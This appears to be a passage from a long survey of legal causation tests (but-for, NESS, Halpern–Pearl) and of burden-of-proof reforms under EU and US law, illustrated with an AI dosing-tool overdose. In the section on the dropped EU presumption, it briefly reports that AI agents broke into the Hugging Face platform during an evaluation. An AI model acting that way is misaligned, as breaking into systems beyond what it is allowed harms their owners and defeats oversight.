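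Moore also holds that causation comes in degrees. Courts sometimes divide damages according to the strength of each party's causal connection to the harm, especially under strict liability, where there may be no fault to compare. In one of Moore's examples, one attacker stabs a victim fatally and another inflicts a lesser wound. The victim bleeds to death, mostly from the fatal wound. The lesser wound was neither necessary nor sufficient for the death, but considerable legal authority counts it as a cause.

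The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does not count the second attacker's act as a cause, for the same reason that it excluded the smaller polluter when the larger discharge was more than enough. If causation comes in degrees, one can say that the second attacker caused the death to a small extent. Halpern's numerical measure, the degree of responsibility, cannot express this, because it is zero for anything that the definition does not count as a cause.

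Moore's broadest argument is that the repairs to the but-for test, of which he counts six, amount to quite different theories of causation. The NESS test relies on general causal laws. "Substantial factor" leaves causation undefined. Some criminal courts in effect ask whether the defendant's act was necessary for the *chance* of harm that the victim faced, which is a theory about probability. If Moore is right, adopting a formal definition would mean choosing one of several concepts that courts now use, rather than making a single existing concept precise, and someone would have to defend the choice.

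### What the law wants causes for

In Stapleton's view, that defence should come from the law's own purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she proposed in 2015 that courts find either that the harm would not have happened without the conduct or that the conduct made an "actual contribution" to it. Moore calls this second idea "primitive and mysterious" and makes much the same complaint about "substantial factor".

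The complaint is fair, but it also applies to much of the law. Jurors decide whether a driver took "reasonable care" without a formula, and few people think they should have one. The stronger objection to "actual contribution" is that it gives a judge little help when two experts disagree about whether something contributed.

Legal economists illustrate how the legal test for cause might depend on the law's purpose. If liability exists to give people an incentive to be careful, a court could count conduct as a cause whenever it made the harm more probable. A developer's failure to run its safety tests would then count as a cause of an overdose even if the tool worked perfectly and someone caused the overdose by writing down the wrong dose. Moore replies that if tort law exists to make people repair the harm they do, the court has to find out who actually caused it, so he thinks lawyers cannot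 avoid the philosophy of causation.

For the same reason, Moore doubts that courts should adopt ordinary people's concept of a cause, which some scholars now reconstruct using causal models. Whether a person caused a death should not depend on what most people believe about causation. This is a problem for the Halpern–Pearl definition, because its supporters keep adjusting it to fit intuitions. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) cite experiments in which people's moral beliefs affected their judgments about causes.

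Some sceptics go further than Moore or Stapleton. In the 1920s Henry Edgerton, one of the American Legal Realists, pointed out that courts held a careless fire-starter liable if his fire merged with another that was also somebody's fault, but not if the other fire was natural or innocent. The flames were the same in both cases, so Edgerton concluded that factual cause was a matter of policy. Wright's simpler explanation is that both fires were causes and only the liability differs. In the 1980s Mark Kelman inferred from the failings of the NESS test that factual cause could not be a matter of fact at all. That does not follow, because factual cause may be real even if the NESS test defines it badly.

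### Judging a definition by a few small examples

Clark Glymour and colleagues, who devised the ranch vote, also object to testing definitions against intuitions about a few small examples. Those examples are a tiny fraction of the possible cases. There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible rules for turning five yes-or-no votes into a yes-or-no result, and the ranch vote uses one of them. A definition could match intuition in every famous example and still give strange answers under most of the other rules.

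A partial answer is that courts only need a definition that works for the cases that come before them, not for every conceivable voting rule. But intuitions are least reliable for large and unfamiliar systems, where a court would most want help from a formula. Nobody has a confident opinion about which of 40 interacting software components caused a failure until someone explains how the components work.

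### One injury, two models

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, A causes B only relative to a particular model, and two reasonable models of the same event can give different results.

Suppose the hospital's dosing tool sends its orders straight to an infusion pump. The tool orders a tenfold dose. Moments later, a doctor who has misread the chart enters the same dose. The pump runs the first order it receives and ignores duplicates, so it runs the tool's order, and the patient is harmed.

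The developer's expert uses three variables: T (the tool orders the dose), D (the doctor orders it) and H (the patient is harmed). The doctor's expert adds two more, RT (the pump runs the tool's order) and RD (the pump runs the doctor's order).

| | Developer's model | Doctor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | H = max(T, D) | RT = T; RD = min(D, 1 − RT); H = max(RT, RD) |
| Tool's order | Part of a joint cause | A cause by itself |
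| Doctor's order | Part of a joint cause | Neither a cause nor part of one |

The developer's model has the same form as the forest fire model, and the doctor's has the same form as the model of Suzy and Billy. RD was actually 0, and holding it at 0 makes the harm depend only on the tool's order.

Both models correctly predict whether the patient is harmed for every combination of the two orders, so testing those combinations could not refute either model. The developer's expert can argue that the pump's treatment of duplicates is a technical detail that made no difference to the dose.

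In this case the doctor has the better argument, because the pump's log records a real event and shows which order it ran.

Sometimes there is no log. The lamp discussed earlier has three switches and lights if at least two of them are in the same position. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) describes another lamp, which lights if at least one of the three positions has no switch in it. With three switches and three positions, these conditions always hold together, so the lamps behave identically. If switch A is at 1 and B and C are at −1, the original lamp lights because B and C match, and A is irrelevant. The other lamp lights because no switch is at 0, which is partly because A is at 1.

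Halpern later noted that the modified definition counts A as a cause in the second story only if the model has extra variables describing how the lamp works. Someone who could only flip the switches could not tell which lamp it was. Engineers testing an AI system may be in the same position, since they can learn which outputs follow from which inputs without learning how the system produces them.

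Halpern also proved that the answer to "did A cause B?" can switch between yes and no infinitely often as a modeller keeps adding variables, even if the relations among the existing variables stay the same. Under suitable assumptions about normality, the answer can switch only once, from yes to no.

This result is less reassuring in court than in theory. Under those assumptions extra detail could only remove causes, so a claimant would offer a simple model and the defendant would keep adding to it. The proof also concerns the updated version of the definition. Under the modified version without normality, extra detail can turn a non-cause into a cause, as it does for switch A.

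### When each side brings its own model

Halpern welcomes arguments about models because lawyers already have them all the time. Halpern and Hitchcock say that people can in principle check a model's equations against the world, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer might blame a road accident on the design of the road, an educator on the driver's training, and a sociologist on the pub nearby. Each could build a model that supports their answer.

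Halpern and Hitchcock recognize that a lawyer who blames faulty brakes must be able to justify the causal model, and that the opponent needs to know which objections to it are legitimate. They offer some guidance, but Halpern concedes that the existing rules of thumb for choosing variables are not definitive. If the model includes normality, the parties can also dispute what is normal.

A trial can handle some of these disputes well. The pump's log is ordinary evidence, and a judge who has seen it can reject the developer's model. The case of the car without brakes is harder. *A Causal Model Checker for Legal Cases* (Liepiņa, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) includes a variable F for "the brakes fail when the driver presses the pedal". The driver didn't press the pedal, so F was 0. If we hold F at 0 and suppose the driver pressed the pedal, the car stops. In this model, the driver's omission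 is therefore a cause and the defect is not.

The driver's lawyer could write a similar model with the roles reversed. Let U be 1 if the driver leaves *working* brakes unused, and 0 otherwise. The brakes did not work, so U was 0. If we hold U at 0 and suppose that the brakes were sound, the driver uses them and the car stops. In this model, the defect is a cause and the driver's omission is not.

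In both models, the same events happen and the car would have stopped under the same conditions. No witness or document could help a judge choose between them, and choosing one comes very close to deciding who caused the crash. Moore would reject both, because he thinks one omission cannot pre-empt another.

So Halpern's reply works when the dispute is about a fact that one model leaves out, but not when it is about which of two true descriptions matters. Formal models would still be useful in the second kind of dispute, because each expert would have to write down every variable and equation. The judge could then see that the result depended on F and U, which would not be clear from a bare claim about a "substantial factor".

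### Six cases in a model checker

Liepiņa and colleagues built a program that takes a model of a case and reports which facts were causes. It uses three notions of cause, some in several variants. The first, an *abductive explanation*, is a smallest set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome. The second is the NESS test, which they also tried in a "stepwise" version that works link by link, like Beckers's. The third is actual cause, by which they mean the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

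They chose six cases:

- **Asbestos:** a worker dies of cancer after exposure at three companies, where any two exposures would have been enough. They base this on the English case *Fairchild v Glenhaven*.
- **Tobacco:** a gene makes people both smoke and develop cancer, as American tobacco companies suggested.
- **Double shooting:** a man named Bush shoots another named Geller dead in Brooklyn in 1973, and Dlugash then shoots the body.
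- **Leukaemia:** Italian parents refuse chemotherapy for their child, who dies.
- **Car accident:** *Saunders System v. Adams*, the car without brakes.
- **War crime:** a soldier shoots a prisoner whom a sergeant would otherwise have shot.

The table shows the most revealing question in each case.

| Was this a cause by itself? | Expected answer | Abductive explanation | Plain NESS | Stepwise NESS | Actual cause |
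|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's asbestos | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smoking, if the gene explains everything | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dlugash's shots | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The parents' refusal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The defective brakes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The soldier's shot | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Stepwise NESS and actual cause each fail to give one of these answers. Actual cause fails on asbestos because it counts only pairs of exposures as causes, so it would give the court's answer if parts of causes also counted as causes. Stepwise NESS fails on the war crime because the prisoner was certain to die whatever the soldier did. Plain NESS counts Dlugash's shots as a cause for the same reason Halpern thought it would count the poisoned tea as one.

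Actual cause gives the right answer about the soldier, but it also counts his refusal as a cause of the death if he refuses to shoot and the sergeant kills the prisoner. Beckers called a very similar result absurd when the plain NESS test produced it for the two assassins.

The agreement with courts is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. The war crime example comes from the academic literature, and the judges in the tobacco litigation rejected the companies' theory about genes. The asbestos model also simplifies *Fairchild* a great deal. In that case nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the mesothelioma, and a court cannot write the equations without knowing how the harm came about.

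In other cases, the equations contain most of the answer. The model of the double shooting specifies that Dlugash kills Geller only if Bush has not already done so, and a person had to decide that before the program could run.

Liepiņa and colleagues conclude that lawyers should treat the notions as a toolbox and choose the one that suits the case. This concedes a lot to the sceptics, because a lawyer who must recognize pre-emption in order to choose the right test for it has already made most of the causal judgment that the test was meant to provide. Their other claim, that building the models exposes hidden assumptions, seems better founded, as the two models of the car show.

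### How hard the calculation is

The program answered every question within 10 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and each question about actual cause took less than half a second. Larger models could take far longer, because the number of contingencies doubles with each additional variable that one can hold fixed. The five-variable model of the overdose has three variables besides the tool's recommendation and the harm, which gives 2³ = 8 contingencies, while 30 such variables would give more than a billion.

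Computer scientists classify problems by how hard they are in the worst case. A proposed solution to a problem in the class NP is easy to check, but finding one may be hard, as with a large sudoku. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a method that solves them all in a time that grows only moderately with their size. The classes above NP include Σ₂ᴾ, whose problems resemble asking whether a chess player has a move that wins against every possible reply.

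| Version | Difficulty of checking a proposed cause | What one has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete if every variable has two values; Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | Some contingency works, however one resets the remaining variables to their actual values |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᴾ-complete | The same for any part of the contingency, and that no smaller part of the cause would do |
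| Modified (2015) | D₁ᴾ-complete | Some contingency works, and no smaller part of the cause would do |

The letter D marks problems that require both finding something that works and showing that nothing smaller does. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz obtained the results for the original version. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz et al., 2014) showed that the 2005 revision changed the difficulty, and it introduced the D classes to describe that change. The modified version is easier because it has no resettings to check.

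These are worst cases, and recent programs often do much better. In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) developed a search that keeps only the most promising combinations of changes at each step. On 300 small random models, it found exactly the right set of causes 59 percent of the time when it kept four combinations, and 83 percent when it kept 256. Their second method works backwards from the outcome through its direct causes. In a computer-security example with ten attackers and more than 100 variables, it found every cause in about 1.2 seconds, though they acknowledge that the example's structure suits the method.

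Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, also work backwards, and prove that their method finds all the causes and nothing else. It completed all 390 random test models, which had 3 to 15 variables. With 16 variables it ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes, and each further two-valued variable doubles the number of configurations it has to store. The method can still handle any of the six legal cases, but not a detailed model of a large AI system.

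Mistakes in the model were a bigger problem than the size of the search. Reyd and colleagues gave their exact method faulty diagrams of which variables directly affect which. The share of models it solved completely fell from 100 percent to 40 percent when they removed up to one link per variable, and to 14 percent when they removed up to two. Adding false links made the search slower but did not change the answers. An expert who is unsure whether one component affects another should therefore include the link.

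Randomness is another difficulty. Reyd and colleagues tested models in which every variable had a 10 percent chance of taking a wrong value. The user of their method has to decide how improbable the outcome must become before it counts as prevented. The search solved about 70 percent of the models with a threshold of 30 percent, but fewer than 40 percent with a threshold of 15 percent. A court would also have to choose a threshold, and the definition does not supply one.

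All of these programs also require information about what would happen under each intervention they test. An engineer can often get this for a dosing tool by rerunning it with different settings and recording what it recommends, but nobody can rerun the nurse's actions under different conditions.

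## Changing the rules of proof instead of the definition

The developer of the dosing tool can rerun it to see what it recommends under different settings. The patient usually can't, because the developer has the model and its test results, and the hospital has the logs. Reformers think this lack of evidence, rather than a poor definition of cause, is the main obstacle for people injured by AI systems.

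Sometimes even the developer cannot explain an AI system's output. In Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, compared this problem to older disputes over drugs, toxic substances and medical malpractice, where the evidence of causation was often probabilistic.

Courts or legislatures could make companies disclose evidence, presume causation unless the company disproves it, or impose strict liability. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant must still prove causation. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, argues that causation matters even more under strict liability, because no breach of duty connects the defendant with the harm.

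### Hunters, pills and asbestos

Courts have relaxed the proof of causation before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a third, Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The chance was 50 percent for each hunter, which is not "more likely than not", so under the ordinary rule Summers would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. The court thought it fairer for them to bear the uncertainty than for Summers to, because both had been careless towards him.

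This reasoning doesn't extend easily to a large industry. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one made her mother's pills. The same court held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the market, each would pay damages in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

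The rule makes more sense across many cases than in any one of them. Suppose a company sold 10 percent of the pills, and 1,000 women each suffered $1 million in harm. The company probably injured about 100 of them, causing $100 million in harm. Paying a tenth of every claim also costs it $100 million, although it did not injure most of the women it pays.

New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based each company's liability on its share of the national market, and a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay even if it could prove that a particular claimant's mother took another company's pills.

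In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), an English asbestos case, no one could establish scientifically which employer was responsible. The House of Lords held that an employer could be held liable if its breach had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma. In 2006 the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but Parliament soon restored liability for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

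Courts can also redefine the harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42 percent to 25 percent. He could not prove that prompt treatment would probably have saved him, because his chance would have been below half even with it. If the law had treated the lost chance as the injury, he could have recovered 17 percent of the full damages. The House of Lords rejected this approach by three votes to two. The highest court of Massachusetts accepted such claims in medical malpractice cases in 2008.

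| Approach | What the claimant must show | Can a defendant escape by disproving causation? | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | Every defendant was careless, and one of them caused the injury | Yes | Whole loss |
| *Sindell* | The defendants made a substantial share of the drug | Yes | Share of the market |
| *Hymowitz* | The defendant sold the drug for use in pregnancy | No | Share of the national market |
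| *Fairchild* | The breach materially increased the risk | In principle, but the science did not allow it | Whole loss, for mesothelioma |
| Loss of a chance | The breach probably reduced the chance of a better outcome | Yes, by showing that it did not reduce the chance | Value of the lost chance |

*Summers* and *Sindell* relax the proof of causation, while *Hymowitz* drops the requirement that the defendant caused the particular claimant's injury. *Fairchild* in practice drops that requirement too, because the employer only has to have caused a risk. The loss-of-a-chance doctrine keeps the but-for test but applies it to a different harm.

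Dividing liability by market share would suit most AI harms poorly. The DES makers sold the same drug, whereas two dosing tools may have very different error rates, and the hospital normally knows which one it bought. The rule might be more appealing if criminals used an unidentified model to write malware, but it would make a developer with good safeguards pay as much as a careless one with the same market share. The loss-of-a-chance approach fits the overdose better. If a working alert would have given the patient a 40 percent chance of escaping injury, the patient would lose under the ordinary English rule but might recover 40 percent of the damages from a hospital in Massachusetts.

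### What the EU directive presumes

The European Union's product liability directive relies mainly on disclosure and presumptions. The EU's top court had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective if devices in the same group failed unusually often, without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national judges to infer causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

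Since software counts as a product under Article 4, the companies behind the dosing tool and the alert are manufacturers, and so is a hospital that develops a tool for its own use. Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. This could include the developer of a foundation model that another firm built into the tool.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. The silent alert's failure would therefore be evidence of a defect, whatever the cause.

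Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. This last power may matter as much as disclosure itself, because a patient can't learn much from millions of model parameters.

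Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but provides several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- It presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of this damage.
- It presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
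- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure, and shows that what remains to be proved is likely.

A claimant can use the presumption based on a malfunction only after showing that the malfunction caused the damage. A patient could use it if the hospital's log showed that the nurse copied the tenfold dose from the tool. The patient would not then have to find the mistake in the training data or the code.

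Under the presumption based on typical damage, a defect's general tendency to cause a kind of harm is provisional evidence that it caused the harm in a particular case. Suppose the patient proves that the tool was defective because it had no upper dose limit. An overdose is the typical result of such a defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused the patient's overdose unless the developer shows otherwise. The patient does not have to prove what the nurse would have done if a limit had blocked the dose.

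The presumption for excessive difficulties adds more in some countries than in others. If "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant in Ireland who meets that requirement has already met the ordinary civil standard. German judges normally have to be close to certain, so the presumption could change the result there.

Defendants may rebut any of these presumptions, although the directive does not specify how much evidence that takes. Article 11 also gives them separate defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Another applies if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but a manufacturer cannot use this defence for defects in software, including updates, that remained within its control. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else, such as the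 nurse, also contributed to the damage.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, loss of non-professional data, and the losses that follow from these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

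### The start date and progress in member states

Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", which would have left out products released on that day. A correction in May changed this to "after 8 December".

In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully written the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since written it into law too. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

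Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. After the deadline, an Austrian court would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it could not apply Article 10 as if parliament had enacted it.

National laws may also differ, even though the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its own rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

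### The presumption Europe dropped

A patient who sues a hospital for using a tool carelessly gets little help from the directive, because the hospital is normally not the manufacturer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault.

The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. It would also have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. To obtain the presumption, the claimant had to show three things:

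1. The defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. A court could presume this breach if the defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach influenced the output or the failure to produce one.
3. The output, or the failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

The court would not have applied the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the court would have applied the presumption only if it considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

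The presumption covered only part of the causal chain. In the overdose case, it could have connected the developer's careless training with the tool's recommendation (T in the earlier model), but the patient would still have had to prove that the recommendation led to the injury (H). This limit was sensible because patients are least able to find evidence about what happens inside the model, whereas nurses can testify and hospitals keep records about what happened after the recommendation.

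The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full rulebook.

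Recent accidents during testing have given the supporters a new argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Hugging Face could not claim under the product liability directive because it is a company. Even an injured individual might face the defence that the developer had not yet put the model on the market or into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither people nor businesses in Europe are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

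### The American position

The United States has no equivalent of Article 10 for AI. In October 2024, the Council of the American Law Institute approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, that would adapt existing tort law. Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale lead the work, which focuses on bodily injury and property damage. The Institute scheduled a meeting of advisers and members on the latest draft for June 2026. The project is unfinished, and courts will not have to follow the completed principles.

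California's narrower law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault.

The statute therefore doesn't reduce what the patient has to prove, and it deprives defendants of little on factual cause. If the tool would not have made the error without the developer's careless training, the training was a but-for cause no matter how independently the tool behaved. The autonomy argument would have been stronger on proximate cause, where a developer might have compared the AI to a person whose free choice relieves an earlier actor of liability.

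The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court, but those people would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead give developers that publish specified information about their models immunity from many claims over errors made while a doctor, lawyer or other professional was using them. In the overdose case, that could leave the patient with a claim against the hospital alone, even if everyone agreed that the tool had caused the injury. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

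*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a bill the Future of Life Institute wrote for states to adopt, would classify the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow courts to hold each of several companies in the supply chain liable for the whole loss.

Calling software a product does not make American liability fully strict. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that the Institute's 1998 restatement on products moved design defects to a risk-utility test, which is closer to negligence. A bad dosing recommendation usually comes from the tool's design or training, not from a flaw in one copy, so the patient may have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented it. Under a rule of strict liability for malfunctions, the patient would not have to show this but would still have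 to prove causation.

### Paying for harm one did not cause

Presumptions will sometimes make a company pay for an injury it did not cause, which worries industry groups. BDI (2026), the main federation of German industry, objects that easier proof and new disclosure duties upset the balance of the old law and could encourage abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly.

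Defenders of burden-shifting can answer that the ordinary rule also makes mistakes, because it wrongly denies compensation to some injured people. In *Summers*, it would have left the victim with nothing even though one of the two defendants had certainly shot him. But this answer is weaker for the EU directive than for *Summers*, where both hunters had been careless. A developer under the directive may have taken every reasonable precaution, and the defect may not have caused the injury. The *Summers* argument fits the withdrawn proposal better, because the proposal required fault before the court presumed causation.

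Much depends on the standard for rebuttal. Suppose 100 patients suffer equally serious overdoses in hospitals that use a defective tool. The defect caused 20 of the overdoses and copying errors caused the other 80, but no records show which overdoses had which cause.

| Rule | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|
| The patient must prove causation on the balance of probabilities | No injuries, since each patient has only a 20 percent case |
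| The court presumes causation, and only evidence about the particular patient can rebut it | 100 injuries |
| The court presumes causation, but the 80 percent figure is enough to rebut it | No injuries |
| The developer pays each patient 20 percent | The equivalent of 20 injuries |

Only the proportional rule makes the developer pay for as much harm as the defect caused. It still gives money to 80 people the defect did not injure, and pays the other 20 only a fifth of their losses. It also requires knowing the 20 percent figure, which the parties often dispute.

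Companies may withdraw useful tools if they have to pay for far more harm than they cause. This is a serious worry for a dosing tool that halves the number of overdoses, because its developer would face claims over the remaining errors and get no credit in court for the ones it prevented. Higher prices could help cover these claims, since hospitals should be willing to pay more for a tool that prevents injuries. Developers could also reduce their exposure by keeping better logs, which they could use to rebut a presumption. One of the better arguments for presumptions is that they give the party that controls the evidence a reason to preserve it.

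Wider liability also has a financial cost, even if courts make no mistakes. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article listed in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. The article says this cost is left out of the common argument that commercial distributors should be strictly liable because AI systems are so opaque that claimants will seldom be able to prove negligence or a defect. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also listed there, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for claims against foundation model developers. Neither objection applies to ordering disclosure, which seems the easiest of these reforms to defend.

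### Rebutting a presumption

An unrebutted presumption of causation can decide a case without a definition of cause. If investigators had been unable to tell what went wrong in the Uber crash, a court could have simply presumed causation. But once the developer offers evidence, the court has to decide whether that evidence disproves causation, which requires a definition of cause.

Often every definition gives the same answer. In *Summers*, a hunter who proved that the pellet came from the other gun would have escaped under all of them. But suppose the overdosed patient has the benefit of a presumption against the dosing tool's developer, and the developer proves one of the following:

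| What the developer proves | But-for test | NESS test | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse never looked at the tool and took the wrong dose from the chart | Rebutted | Rebutted | Rebutted |
| The nurse followed the tool, but would otherwise have misread the chart and given the same dose | Rebutted | Not rebutted | Not rebutted, if the model includes the misreading |
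| The tool and a doctor ordered the same overdose together, and either order was enough | Rebutted, unless the court makes an exception | Not rebutted | Not rebutted, if part of a cause counts as a cause |

In the last two rows, the parties agree on the facts, so shifting the burden of proof cannot settle their dispute and the court has to choose a test.

The directive does not define "causal link", so national courts will presumably start with the tests they already use. The same evidence could then rebut the presumption in one country but not in another, even though the directive is meant to give people the same protection throughout the EU. The EU's top court may eventually have to decide how far those tests can differ.

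## When several AI systems or safeguards fail together

The tests of causation disagree most when several components fail in the same incident. Three small cases bring out the differences:

- A bank refuses a loan if at least two of its three scoring models reject the applicant. All three wrongly reject a good applicant.
- An AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's only copy of a file. Another company's agent was about to delete it a few seconds later.
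- In a variant of the hospital overdose, an alert prevents the overdose only if it fires and the nurse reads it. The alert does not fire, and the nurse, who closes every alert unread, would not have read it.

The table's last column gives the usual result for cases involving people rather than machines, according to the patterns Moore lists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Was this a cause of the harm? | But-for test | NESS test | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Usual result in court |
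|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's rejection | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Liable |
| The earlier deletion | No | Yes | Yes | Liable |
| The deletion that was about to happen | No | No | No | Not liable |
| The alert's silence | No | Yes, but disputed | Part of a cause | Usually not liable |
| The nurse's failure to read alerts | No | Yes, but disputed | Part of a cause | Usually not liable |

In the loan case, changing one model's answer leaves two rejections, and the bank still refuses, so no single rejection is a but-for cause. The NESS test counts all three rejections as causes, because any two were enough for a refusal and, within each pair, neither was enough without the other. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, each pair is a joint cause, because two answers must change for the loan to be approved.

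The but-for test gives a perverse result here. If only two models had made a mistake, each mistake would have been a but-for cause, yet a third mistake clears everyone. In practice the problem will often be smaller, because the models may share a supplier. If one vendor built two of them, a court can ask what would have happened had the vendor built both carefully. The applicant would have faced only one rejection, so the vendor's carelessness was a but-for cause. A data supplier's bad records would also be a but-for cause if they caused all three mistakes.

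The file case is an example of pre-emption, like Suzy and Billy's rocks. The second agent never actually deleted the file, and if we hold that fixed and remove the first agent's deletion, the file survives. The customer is complaining about losing the file, so it does little to defend the but-for test to say that the first agent could be blamed for destroying it a few seconds sooner. These cases should be easier to prove than most pre-emption cases, since computer logs usually record which agent acted first.

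### The silent alert and the inattentive nurse

The alert's supplier can argue that the nurse would have ignored the alert anyway, and the nurse can reply that there was no alert to read. Let A be 1 if the alert fires, R be 1 if the nurse reads alerts, and H be 1 if the patient is harmed. Given the bad recommendation, H = max(1 − A, 1 − R), and both A and R are 0. Setting only one of them to 1 leaves the patient harmed, so both arguments succeed under the but-for test. Because setting both to 1 prevents the overdose, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes the two omissions a joint cause.

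A straightforward use of the NESS test counts both as well. A bad recommendation and a silent alert are enough for the overdose whether or not the nurse ignores alerts, and a bad recommendation and a nurse who ignores alerts are enough whether or not the alert fires. But David Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, showed that the test's supporters do not apply it consistently. In the case of the car without brakes, Wright had argued that only the driver's failure to brake was a cause, because defective brakes make a difference only if someone tries to use them. Fischer replied that the same reasoning would make the defect the only cause, because failing to press the pedal makes a difference only if the brakes work.

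Hart and Honoré were no more consistent. In one of their examples, two people each fail to turn off a switch, and a fire starts that could have been prevented only if both switches had been off. They counted both failures as causes. Yet they said that an employer who fails to provide safety equipment does not cause a worker's injury if the worker would not have used it.

According to Enno Fischer's *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, Wright has since changed his mind and now agrees with Puppe that the brakes were the cause because they failed before the driver did. In *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, Wright (2025) explains that "[y]ou cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process." On this view, an alert that broke in the morning was a cause of an overdose that afternoon, but the nurse's inattention was not.

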